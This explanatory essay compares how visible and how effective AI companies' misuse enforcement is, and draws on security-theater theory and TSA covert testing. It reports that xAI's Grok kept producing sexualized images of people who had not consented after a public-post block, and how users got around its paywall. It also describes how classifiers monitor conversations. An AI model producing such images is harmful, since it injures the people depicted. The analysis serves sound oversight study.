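# Visible and effective enforcement of AI companies' misuse policies

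## What AI companies do about misuse, and how visible differs from effective

Companies that offer AI models to the public have misuse policies, which many call usage policies, that forbid uses such as writing malware, running scams or making sexual images of real people without their consent. Enforcement is anything a company does to uphold its policy, from training the model to refuse a request to banning the person who made it. Some of this work is easy to see from outside, and companies publish figures about it. Anthropic (2026), the American company behind the chatbot Claude, reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026).

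The number is large and grew almost eightfold in half a year, but this does not establish that Claude did less harm than it otherwise would have. That depends on what the people who lost their accounts would have done with them, and on what they did next. A measure is visible if outsiders can see or count it and effective if it reduces expected harm, and it can be either one without the other.

### The main measures and what an outsider can see

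Enforcement starts before release, when developers train a model to decline certain requests. Refusals are the easiest measure for outsiders to check, because anyone with an account can try a forbidden request. Nine Reuters reporters did this in January 2026 with xAI's chatbot Grok. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person was vulnerable or had not agreed. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, the reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images.

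Filters act on the requests and answers of a model already in use. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of classifiers, versions of Claude that each monitor live conversations for a particular type of violation. When a classifier flags a message, the system can stop the reply, which the user will notice. It can also steer the answer away from harm by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message. The user may then see only an ordinary reply. Another filter compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. Outsiders can see part of this work because Anthropic publishes how many reports it sends to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child exploitation cases (15,079 in the first half of 2026). That total does not measure how much the filters miss.

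When AI companies ban accounts, they can report a total to the public and notify each user, but the notice may not give a reason. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes several people with Russian documents who said they had lost their accounts, some immediately after uploading a Russian passport. Anthropic told one of them, a user in Georgia, that its systems had detected many "signals" of policy violations and that its team had reviewed them, but it did not tell him which rule he had broken. Anthropic's published policy restricts countries, not nationalities, and the company had not commented. The banned users therefore could not tell whether their bans had anything to do with harm.

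The passport uploads were part of an identity check. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, both through an outside firm called Persona. The company says the check is meant to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal duties. It describes the triggers more vaguely, as access to "certain capabilities", routine integrity checks, or other safety and compliance measures. The check is obvious to anyone who faces it, but users can't see whether it stops people who mean harm, who could borrow a document or use another company's model.

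Threat reports are case studies of abuse that a company found and stopped. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes banning a cluster of accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" called the International Burke Institute. Such reports give far more detail than a ban total, but the company chooses which cases to include, and only from those it caught. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. It includes only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so it omits some of the bans from that period.

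Public pledges are visible by nature. Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to thresholds in what its models can do, along with notes on each revision, so anyone can compare the versions. But outsiders depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose to find out whether it follows the policy.

### Security theater

Security theater is the usual name for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. Popik's *Security Theater* traces the term to *Beyond Fear*, a 2003 book by the American security writer Bruce Schneier. It caught on as a description of the new airport checks that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001.

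The term depends on the difference between being secure and feeling secure. Schneier, in *The Feeling and Reality of Security*, points out that people can have either one without the other. Actual security depends on how likely an attack is and how far a countermeasure lowers the odds, while the feeling is a psychological reaction to both. Anyone who sells security can therefore make customers safer and hope they notice, or only make them feel safer and hope they don't notice the difference. Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, gives the example of office buildings where a guard looks at every visitor's photo ID, though nobody has explained how having an ID makes a visitor harmless. He adds that the best defenses against terrorism, such as investigation and intelligence work, are "largely invisible", which makes them unattractive to politicians who need to be seen acting.

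Schneier (2007), in *In Praise of Security Theater*, defends some security theater because people who overrate a danger make bad decisions, and theater can bring their fear closer to the actual risk. One example is a hospital that fastens radio tags to newborns' ankles, so that an alarm sounds if a baby passes the ward doors. About 233 infants were abducted in the United States over 22 years, with some four million births a year, which puts the risk at one in 375,000. Infant mortality was one in 145. The tags can remove very little danger, but they calm parents whose fear is out of proportion to the risk. Tamper-resistant seals on medicines, which appeared after well-publicized poisonings in the 1980s, worked the same way. A syringe can pierce the seal, yet the seals brought public fear down to something nearer the actual, minimal risk.

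This defense holds only while the real danger stays small. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, reports an objection from the audience at one of Schneier's talks that if the situation gets worse, people will still feel safe and underestimate the threat. The objection has some force for AI. Among the 832 accounts that Anthropic studied, the share it scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. The sample was selected, so the rise is only suggestive. If it reflects a real trend, a measure that rightly calmed people at the start of that year could mislead them by the end, even if the measure itself didn't change.

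### Effect and the counterfactual

The effect of a measure is the difference between the harm that occurs with it and the harm that would have occurred without it. Analysts cannot observe what would have happened without the measure (the counterfactual), so they have to estimate it, for example from the period before the measure or from a similar place that did not adopt it. This is easy for some kinds of security. Schneier notes that society would soon learn whether a new burglar alarm worked, because burglaries are common and anyone can follow the crime rate. But if someone sold a national antiterrorism system and there were no attacks before or after it, the record would look the same whether or not the system worked.

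Much AI misuse falls between these cases, and the estimate depends heavily on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available to them. One threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy concerns models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Uplift is small for a scammer who would otherwise copy last year's messages, so a ban does little to hinder them. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* found that malicious users were fitting AI into their existing ways of working, not building new ones around it.

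Blocking one route can also displace harm to another target, method, country or provider. In October 2024, OpenAI wrote about a Russian influence operation it called "Stop News". A year later, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the company was banning accounts that appeared to belong to the same operation, which had also been using other companies' AI tools to make videos. In an interview quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Airport Kabuki*, Schneier says that, as a general rule, defending particular targets makes people safer only if targets and tactics are scarce. Otherwise attackers pick new ones. By that rule, blocking misuse of one AI model would help most when few other models can do the same job.

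Suppose a company bans 1,000 people who use its model to write phishing emails. Of these, 600 open new accounts, 250 move to a competitor's model, and 150 go back to writing the emails themselves. The company reports 1,000 bans. Apart from some lost time, the bans affect only the 150, who lose the model's help but can still defraud people.

### Four combinations

A measure can be visible, effective, both or neither. Measures applied to Grok within a single week of January 2026 include examples of two of these four groups.

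After Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini on December 31, users flocked to Grok's public account on the social network X to have it undress people in photographs. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between that day and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. On January 14, X announced that it would block Grok from making such images in public posts. The block was visible and, within limits, effective. Reuters found that the flood of images from the public account had stopped. The block also removed the images' audience, because Grok had been publishing them directly to X. Part of the decline may have come from users losing interest. But the block covered only public posts. The Independent reported that when the Reuters reporters prompted the chatbot themselves, it produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January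 and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month.

Five days before the block, xAI announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. This is the best candidate for a measure that was visible but not effective. According to TechSpot (2026), the paywall stopped free users from making requests in public replies to Grok, but they could still edit images on X's desktop site, in its app (by long-pressing a picture) and in the separate Grok app. The paywall may still have deterred some people, as the evidence against it is that these routes stayed open, not a count of images before and after.

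Effective measures that nobody sees are harder to illustrate. One possible example is OpenAI's response to a malware project it named ScopeCreep. According to the June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the developer used ChatGPT to speed up the work, which let OpenAI spot it early. OpenAI banned the accounts, and industry partners took down the online repository that held the malicious code. The company claimed only that this "may have" limited the damage. Potential victims would have noticed nothing. Outsiders know of the case because OpenAI chose to publish it, and they cannot count similar cases it did not publish.

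OpenAI's ban of a ChatGPT user who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 was neither visible nor effective. In a letter to the Canadian government, the company's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had flagged the account, human reviewers had looked at it, and OpenAI had banned it in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI did not refer the case to the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. After the attacker's name became public, the company discovered a second account that its system for catching returning offenders had missed, so the ban had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not alerting the police, DW reported. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, and one case does not prove that bans are useless in general.

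### Effect and motive

Critics of the Grok paywall questioned both its effect and the motive behind it. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), the deepfakes expert Henry Ajder argued that payment details would not identify offenders, since people can give false information and use temporary payment methods. A test could settle that claim. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whom users had targeted with deepfakes, also said the paywall did not work, but she questioned the motive too, calling it "a money grab" and a move made in anticipation of inquiries from law enforcement.

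The phrase "security theater" makes it easy to confuse claims about a measure's purpose with claims about its effect. In 2007 Schneier defined theater by its purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". In 2009 Schneier defined it by its result, as measures that make people feel more secure while doing nothing to improve their security. If a hospital buys ankle tags to soothe parents, the tags are theater in the 2007 sense even if one later stops an abductor. If an engineer sincerely builds a filter that catches nothing, the filter is theater only in the 2009 sense. A measure that a company chose for its looks can even improve security, if seeing it deters some would-be offenders.

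Evidence that a measure does little doesn't establish why a company chose it. Evidence of motive has to come from how the company made the decision, including what staff knew about the measure's likely effect, which alternatives they rejected, and what they wrote to each other at the time. Timing is weak evidence. For example, xAI announced the paywall the day after the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. The company could equally have been trying to placate regulators or hurrying to fix a problem it had underestimated.

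### Why a count cannot show effect

The 11.4 million bans can now go into a simple equation. Let *V* be the number of accounts that broke the rules, *d* the detection rate (the share of violations that the system catches) and *F* the number of accounts banned by mistake. The number of bans is then

*B* = *dV* + *F*.

Anthropic publishes *B*. If *F* is close to zero, the same *B* could mean that the company caught 95% of 12 million rule-breaking accounts or 10% of 114 million. An eightfold rise in *B* could likewise come from more abuse, better detection, more mistakes or wider rules. Wider rules are a real possibility because *B* already mixes misuse with other grounds, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, and the grounds change. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic added a ban in October 2026 for users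 who repeatedly treat the model with cruelty.

A denominator would remove some of this ambiguity. Outsiders could produce one for Grok because its images were public. The Decoder reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used an AI-assisted analysis to classify 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made and found that 65% were sexualized, which implies about three million in all. The 65% is an estimate of prevalence, the share of all content that breaks a rule or, in this case, fits a description. Repeating the sampling after a change in enforcement would at least show whether the share had fallen. Nobody outside Anthropic can sample private conversations with Claude like this. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it monitors traffic partly to understand "the prevalence of particular harms", but it publishes its ban total without a prevalence figure.

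## Theory: why organisations choose measures that can be seen

An AI company can publish the number of accounts it bans, but if it spends the same money on investigating how a fraud ring operates, the public may never hear about it. Companies that want credit for preventing misuse therefore have a reason to favor measures that outsiders can count, even where other work would prevent more harm. Scholars developed most of the theory on this before AI companies existed, in studies of governments fighting terrorism and businesses that had to show they were obeying the law.

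### A model of counterterrorism spending

*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) presents a mathematical model of a government, its voters and a terrorist organization. The government can spend on two kinds of counterterrorism. Observable measures each protect against one tactic, as airport screening protects against hijacking, and voters can see how much the government provides. Unobservable measures, such as intelligence work, weaken the whole organization and so reduce every kind of attack, but voters cannot see how much the government provides.

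Officials may care less about terrorism than voters do, and they may also want rents, meaning money or favors for themselves or their allies. They can take these from the hidden budget because nobody outside can check whether they spent it on security. Voters can only reelect or remove the government, based on what they observe. If the government defends aircraft, the terrorists can bomb trains instead, much as real hijackers turned to other kinds of attack after airports brought in metal detectors.

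In this model, whenever the interests of government and voters diverge, electoral pressure leads the government to spend more on observable measures than is best for society. The excess is larger when officials put great weight on rents or care much less about terrorism than voters do. It is also larger when terrorists have many tactics to choose from. Each visible measure covers only one tactic, so visible spending provides less security as the number of tactics grows, but voters can still reward only the spending they see.

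The voters cause this distortion, yet they would be worse off if they demanded anything else. Suppose visible spending stands at the level that would be best if officials were honest. At that level, a dollar does as much good in visible work as it would if spent honestly on hidden work. But officials would keep part of the hidden money, so voters gain when a dollar moves to visible work. Further moves help them until visible measures become so wasteful that another dollar there does less good than the honestly spent part of a hidden dollar.

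Bueno de Mesquita suggests that voters can reduce the problem by making reelection more valuable, for example by expecting less from the government on public services unrelated to security. Voters can more easily hold an official to their wishes when the official has more to lose.

The argument assumes that voters cannot judge hidden work by its results, which is reasonable for terrorism but would be a poor assumption for burglary. The visible measures in the model are effective, but the government buys too many of them.

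### A worked example

A simpler version with invented numbers makes the trade-off easier to follow. A government has 10 units to spend. Attackers always take the least defended route, and an attack on an undefended route succeeds half the time. If the government puts *a* units of visible defense on a route, the chance of success there is

0.5 × 2^(−*a*/5),

so every five units halve it. Hidden work instead cuts the attackers' resources, by 6% of the original amount per unit. Expected harm is the chance of success multiplied by the share of resources the attackers have left.

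When attackers have two routes, spending all 10 units on protecting one achieves nothing, because they use the other and harm stays at 0.5. Splitting the money evenly lowers harm to 0.25. Hidden spending lowers it further, to 0.20, if officials divert none of the money, because 10 units remove 60% of the attackers' resources. But if officials divert 60% of the hidden budget, they spend only four units against the attackers, and harm is 0.38.

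| Attack routes | All visible | All hidden, spent honestly | All hidden, 60% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

With two routes, voters would prefer a hidden budget that officials spend honestly, but they cannot tell whether they are getting one. Visible spending is better for them once they expect officials to divert more than a sixth of the hidden money. With six routes, visible spending spreads the 10 units so thinly that harm stays at about 0.40, and even the heavily diverted hidden budget does better. Voters should then tolerate diversion of up to about two thirds. With these numbers, mixing the two kinds of spending never beats the better of the two alone, though it could with others.

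Whether the public is right to insist on visible measures depends on how far it can trust the people who spend money on hidden ones, and on how many other routes attackers have. The public can judge both only roughly, and people who think mainly of the last attack will probably underestimate the number of routes.

### Blame

Voters in the model reward effort they can see. Real voters also punish failure, and they punish some failures more than others. Schneier (2011), in *The Dilemma of Counterterrorism Policy*, says an institution responsible for preventing terrorism faces a choice between doing its best to prevent attacks and doing its best to avoid blame for them. He was introducing experiments by McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), reported in *A policy maker's dilemma*.

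The researchers first asked 60 undergraduates how the US Department of Homeland Security should set its budget. Most (55%) wanted it to balance the likelihood of attacks against their consequences. Only 1% wanted it to concentrate on the attacks for which the public would blame it most. The later studies tested whether people's judgments of particular attacks followed the principle most students had endorsed.

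In one study, 111 Princeton students rated how much they would blame the government for failing to stop attacks on well-known buildings, bridges and train stations. At the end of an hour of mostly unrelated questionnaires, they rated how likely terrorists were to attempt each attack. Students assigned more blame for an attack with a hijacked airplane than for one with a truck bomb (3.50 against 2.90 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they thought the truck bomb was more likely (4.70 against 3.69 on a scale from 0 to 10). Blame and likelihood were almost uncorrelated across students. It made no difference whether the questionnaire put the number of deaths at 50 or 300.

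Even people trained in decision analysis set priorities more by blame than by likelihood. McGraw and colleagues recruited 323 members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose work involves weighing outcomes by their probability. Some rated how much they would blame the government for each of 14 attacks, and others rated how likely each attack was. Everyone then rated the budget priority for each attack. On average, a person's priorities correlated at 0.63 with their blame ratings and at 0.23 with their likelihood ratings. When the researchers averaged the ratings for each attack, blame alone accounted for 64% of the variation in priorities and likelihood for 5%.

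In a further study with 115 adults, the correlation between blame and budget priority fell from 0.79 to below 0.36, and was no longer statistically significant, once the researchers controlled for how severe or upsetting the attacks were. The correlation therefore does not show that people set budgets to avoid blame. People seem to want money spent against the attacks they dread, and to blame the government most for the same attacks.

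The last study matters most for officials. Its 180 participants read 12 attack scenarios, and some also saw a ranking of how likely each attack was, attributed to risk experts. Among participants setting budget priorities, the ranking changed the correlation between their ratings and the likelihood ranks from 0.03 to −0.67 (negative because rank 1 meant the most likely attack). Among those assigning blame, the correlation stayed near zero with or without the ranking. An official can therefore persuade the public beforehand to spend according to the odds and still take the full blame when an unlikely attack happens. The evidence for the shift in budget judgments is thin, because it rests on 12 scenarios and only just passes a one-sided significance test.

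McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that they did not survey policymakers or study real decisions, and that their attacks were hypothetical. They also compared kinds of attack and did not ask about visible and hidden defenses, so applying their findings to defenses is an inference, though a natural one. Officials who expect blame for a dreaded attack will want to point to something they did against it, and a checkpoint is easier to point to than an intelligence operation.

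### Compliance on paper

Sociologists describe a more extreme possibility, in which the visible part of an organisation has little to do with its work. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of this research, sets out the linked claims that organisations in the same field come to resemble one another because they adopt structures society regards as proper, and that they decouple these formal structures from their production activities. A firm may set up an office or write a code because respectable firms have one, while its staff go on working much as before.

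Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. The expected structure may fit the daily work poorly, so managers leave staff to sort out the conflict informally. Managers have a reason to avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap between the structure and the work, and outside overseers often accept the structure at face value too. Decoupling is easiest where results are hard to measure, unlike in a bolt factory, which will lose its customers if its bolts break, however it is organized on paper.

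Vague laws make decoupling more likely. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast page on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, summarizes her 1992 article on American civil rights law. Congress had banned discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin but had not clearly defined discrimination, so employers had to work out what the word meant and how to measure compliance. When the people subject to a rule also decide what counts as following it, they tend to choose evidence that they can easily produce.

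The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, followed this process through several areas of American law. She traces the modern compliance industry to the mid-1980s, after revelations of overbilling and kickbacks in the defense industry. Fifty-five contractors agreed to adopt ethics codes and appoint ethics officers to hold off federal regulators, and largely succeeded. The federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 then made similar programs a legal advantage. A court multiplies a convicted company's base fine by between 0.05 and 4, and an "effective" compliance program can cut the fine by up to 60%. The guidelines describe such a program mostly by its parts, such as a written code, training, monitoring, a channel for reporting violations and a senior person in charge.

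Krawiec argues that these signs of an effective program are easy to copy, while courts and regulators find real effectiveness hard to judge, especially after the event. A company that profits from breaking the law can buy the program and carry on. An honest company has to buy it too, because somebody in any large company will eventually break a rule, and companies without a program face harsh penalties. Since both kinds of company have the same program, a court can learn little from it about which kind it is dealing with.

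Her evidence comes from other researchers' studies. In interviews at four large Canadian companies, 57 employees could not give specific instances of an ethics code changing their behavior. Only three large studies had tested the kind of program the guidelines recommend, and none found that it deterred illegal conduct. One of the three, by Marie McKendall and two co-authors, compared companies' programs with their workplace safety violations. Companies with more of the recommended elements had more willful and repeated violations, the kind most likely to involve managers. McKendall and her co-authors speculated that some companies were using the programs as cover. The violations could also have led to the programs, since a company that inspectors keep catching has the most reason to adopt one.

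Three studies without a positive result are weak evidence that compliance programs never work, and Krawiec does not claim this. She writes that most managers are no doubt genuinely committed to preventing violations. The research she cites suggests that the attitude of top management, the firm's culture and what the firm rewards do influence misconduct. These are far harder for outsiders to observe than a written code.

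Companies nevertheless kept spending on compliance. *A Very Special Milestone* (Laufer, 2017) attributes the growth of this private law enforcement to "tease" and "threat" regulation, in which regulators promoted principles of diligence that had no evidence behind them and occasionally threatened companies with enforcement. On this account, regulators share responsibility for the theater because they rewarded the form of compliance without checking whether it worked.

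### How being visible can reduce harm

Some measures reduce harm because people can see them, so visibility is not always the distraction from the real work described above. Deterrence is the clearest case. In the standard economic account, someone breaks a rule if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Offenders act on the chance they perceive, so enforcement that nobody knows about does not discourage anyone, even if it catches people.

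In this theory, account bans are a weak deterrent because the penalty is often small. A scammer profits from opening another account as long as it earns more before the company closes it than it costs to open. If each account earns $50 and a new one costs $5, the company can catch every account without deterring the scammer. Faster detection reduces what each account earns, while an identity check that is hard to cheat raises the cost of opening a new one. Referral to the police adds a penalty that the scammer cannot escape by opening a new account. Publishing a larger ban total does none of these things, although it may lead newcomers to overestimate their chance of getting caught.

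Attackers can also get around deterrence by switching to methods that a measure doesn't cover, which is easier when they can see exactly what it covers. Enforcement deters best when people know that a company is likely to catch them but not how, which means publicizing the monitoring and hiding the method. This could justify Anthropic's vague ban notices. But the vagueness also makes it hard for users to contest mistakes, and a company with no good reason for a ban would benefit from it just as much.

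Visible enforcement can also warn other defenders. A published account of how a fraud ring works lets banks, rival AI companies and potential victims look for the same signs. This helps only if the report contains details they can act on and appears before the criminals change their methods. Companies can share many of these details privately, as OpenAI presumably did with its partners in the ScopeCreep case. A public report also reaches people outside those arrangements, including the criminals.

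Finally, a visible measure can be a signal, in the economist's sense of an action that reveals something about whoever takes it. Suppose a company gains *R* if the public believes that it takes misuse seriously. A measure costs a serious company *c*₁ and a careless one *c*₂. The measure separates the two only if

*c*₁ < *R* < *c*₂.

A careless company then finds the measure too expensive to imitate, so the public can learn something from seeing it. Compliance programs fail this test if Krawiec is right, because the careless company can afford them too. A large ban total is also a weak signal, since a company can reach one by closing inactive or free accounts that bring in no revenue. By contrast, a company could let outsiders plant forbidden requests and publish the share that its systems caught. It would risk little if its detection was good and a great deal if it was poor. A measure that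 costs careful and careless companies the same does not help the public distinguish them, however expensive it is.

### Applying the theory to AI companies

Bueno de Mesquita's model applies to AI companies only by analogy, with the company in place of the government and the public in place of the voters. Refusals, ban totals and identity checks are the observable measures. The hidden work includes tracing networks of accounts, improving detection and passing leads to others. A company can divert money without corruption, because the engineers and computing power that could look for misuse can also improve the product, and outsiders cannot easily tell which they are doing. If the analogy holds, companies will spend too large a share of their safety budgets on what outsiders can see, and that share will grow as a company's interests move further from the public's.

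The number of routes varies widely between kinds of misuse. Phishing resembles the six-route case because a scammer has many other ways to get an email written, so visible defenses on one product do little for society as a whole. If only a few models can give real help with a task, such as a step in making a weapon, visibly blocking each of those few routes may be the best use of the money, particularly if the public has little reason to trust a company's account of its hidden work.

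Blame may also distort enforcement. Even if OpenAI's decision not to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker was reasonable on the evidence at the time, the blame experiments suggest that explaining the odds would probably not reduce the blame afterwards. A company that has learned this may refer many more users to the police than the risk justifies. It may also put more effort into preventing rare, shocking harms than common ones such as fraud.

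The analogy is also weaker because the public cannot vote an AI company out of office. Customers can leave, but most victims of AI-assisted fraud are not customers of the company whose model the criminals used. The pressure to do anything visible may therefore be weaker than in the theoretical model, and a company could spend too little on both visible and hidden work. Regulators have some of the power that the public lacks and, unlike voters, can demand internal records. When they do, they can observe part of the hidden work, which weakens the case for insisting on visible measures.

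AI companies also have audiences that want different things. Legislators may like strictness, but users dislike mistaken bans and refusals of harmless requests. A company that tries to please both has a reason to prefer measures that look impressive in a report and that ordinary customers rarely notice. The model does not cover this kind of compromise because its voters all want the same thing.

Competition gives AI companies another reason to adopt measures that merely displace harm. A government suffers the attack whether terrorists strike an airplane or a train, but an AI company that drives a scammer to a competitor can count that as a success and will not be blamed for the next scam, even though the victims are no better off. However, a scandal at one company can damage the reputation of the others, which weakens this incentive and gives them some reason to share what they know.

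AI companies' enforcement also differs from the model in which measures are visible. In the model, visible measures are narrow and hidden ones are general, and much of the waste comes from that pairing. Anthropic's classifiers, each of which detects one type of violation, are narrow and largely hidden. A ban is visible at least to its target, and it is general because it shuts the person out of every use of the AI model. A company that spent heavily on bans would therefore not necessarily be making the mistake the model describes.

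The part of the theory that applies best to AI companies is that outsiders reward the measures they can count and cannot check the rest. To tell whether companies act on that incentive, outsiders would need to see how they divide their budgets, and they seldom can. Meta's decisions about identity checks for advertisers were an exception.

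## Covert tests of airport screening

Outsiders sometimes learn how often an organization's defenses fail, though they can seldom see how it divides its budget. In a covert test, someone plays the attacker without the defenders knowing. Such tests give an estimate of the detection rate, which is missing from a ban total such as Anthropic's. Airport screening in the United States has a long record of these tests. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created in November 2001, is in charge of the screening.

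### How a covert test works

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, watched 26 of TSA's tests and describes the procedure in *Aviation Security* (2019). Planners write a scenario that specifies the weapon, where the tester will hide it and which part of the screening it has to get past. They warn the airport's security director and the local police. Testers then pose as passengers and try to carry a gun or simulated bomb past the screeners, on their bodies or in their bags. Afterward they go over the result with the screeners. By law, a screener who fails must complete extra training before doing that job again.

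The detection rate is the share of tests in which screeners recognize the item and keep it out of the departure area. It estimates the chance of stopping an attempt of that kind, if somebody makes one. If *d*ᵢ is the chance of stopping an attempt of type *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the share of real attempts that are of that type, the overall rate is

*D* = Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

Suppose a checkpoint catches 90% of guns in bags and 10% of explosives under clothing. Testers who try each equally often will report a catch rate of 50%. If nine out of ten real attackers would use explosives and the rest would use guns, the checkpoint would stop only 18% of attackers.

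### The results from 2015 and 2017

The best-known result leaked in June 2015. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, had sent undercover testers through checkpoints. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), an ABC News story, reported that the testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off the metal detector, but the screeners who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

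That is a failure rate of 96%. With 70 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to a little over 98%, so even at the favorable end screeners would stop only about one attempt in eight. The calculation treats the tests as independent, but tests at the same airport share screeners and machines, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

Government officials confirmed the figure, according to CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015), but DHS did not publish it. The inspector general's unclassified summary that September, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (DHS OIG, 2015), omits the number of tests, the airports and the results. Roth, the inspector general at the time, gave the official account in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address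 Inspector General Findings* (2015). He told senators that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports, whereas ABC had reported "dozens" of airports.

In 2013 TSA's head, John Pistole, explained earlier failures by describing the testers as "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. That explanation does not fit the 2015 tests, because Roth's testers were auditors without special knowledge or training. According to Defense Daily, Roth told a House subcommittee that TSA's own covert tests had shown similar results.

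DHS's better argument was that the checkpoint is one layer among several. Its spokesperson told CNN that such numbers "never look good out of context" and listed other layers, including intelligence work, air marshals and reinforced cockpit doors. Someone who gets a weapon through the checkpoint still has to succeed in using it, and *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026) quotes Schneier himself calling the stronger doors and passengers' readiness to fight back the most consequential improvements since 2001. A checkpoint can also deter plotters without catching everything. If it catches half of all bombs, a plotter has an even chance of losing both the weapon and the person carrying it. At a detection rate of 4%, this risk is too small to deter many plotters, and *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (Schneier, 2015) called the result bad.

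The agency changed its leadership and training. Its new administrator, Peter Neffenger, blamed "a disproportionate focus on speed and efficiency", according to The Washington Times (2015). He stopped sending randomly chosen, unvetted travelers through the lanes for low-risk passengers.

The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017. Kerley and Cook's *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (2017) cites a source familiar with the classified report who said that screening had failed more than half the time. When ABC asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." The official summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), gives no failure rate, but it reports weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures and makes eight recommendations.

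If both leaks are right, the detection rate rose from about 4% to about 20% in two years. The source also described an improvement. But the number of tests in 2017 is not public, and it is unclear whether the testers used the same scenarios, so part of the rise could come from easier tests. Checked-baggage screening, by contrast, had not improved between covert tests in 2009 and 2014, despite an investment of more than $550 million, Roth told the senators.

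### How TSA chose and ran its own tests

Two offices within TSA ran covert tests, but GAO trusted only the Inspection office's results. That office based its scenarios on current intelligence, picked airports at random and limited how soon testers could return to the same airport. For one scenario in fiscal year 2016, it ran 280 tests of whether certain bombs in carry-on bags could get through screening.

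The Security Operations office ran far more tests, but it chose scenarios mostly by professional judgment about which procedures screeners tend to get wrong. TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 scenarios in which attackers used PreCheck lanes, where travelers TSA considers low-risk get lighter screening. Security Operations tested 30 scenarios the following year, one of which involved a PreCheck lane. Officials said they wanted to cover the full range of screening procedures. That makes sense for training, but it means an average across the tests does not estimate the chance of stopping a likely attack.

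Local airport staff ran many of these tests and had trouble keeping them secret. At one airport, GAO saw the official in charge standing at the checkpoint during a test, as he usually did. At another, a screener told GAO that colleagues often knew about a test because officials used the same bag every time. Screeners passed every local test that GAO watched, but GAO saw numerous failures when testers visited from headquarters.

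National figures showed the same pattern. GAO compared the two groups of testers using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In each of three half-year periods, local testers reported higher detection rates at checkpoints than headquarters testers did, by more than the margin TSA allowed. Running more tests with familiar bags doesn't correct this error, because each test repeats it. Yet TSA reported the local rates to the White House budget office each quarter as a measure of performance.

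The problem had already appeared by 2009. According to Defense Daily, the inspector general reported that year that a message on a TSA network had described his testers and mentioned that they traveled as a couple. A TSA official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general about it.

According to the online record of GAO's *Aviation Security*, TSA later concluded that neither its local nor its headquarters test results were reliable enough for national analysis. In March 2020 it developed a replacement called Index Testing, which collects results from selected airports to track detection rates for particular items over time.

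### Why weaknesses stayed open

Covert tests make screening safer only if someone fixes the weaknesses they find. In 2015 TSA created a process to assign each weakness to an office and track it until the office had dealt with it. The Inspection office submitted nine weaknesses, three of them directly about passenger and baggage screening. By September 2018 none had been resolved through the process, although TSA had closed one, two years after its submission, because the responsible office had changed a policy. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years, and three of those had waited four to seven months for an office to take charge.

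According to GAO, the delays occurred because there were no deadlines and no one was responsible for intervening when work stalled. TSA officials pointed to leadership changes, staff turnover and technical fixes that required several offices to cooperate. They had also introduced temporary measures for some weaknesses while the cases were still open.

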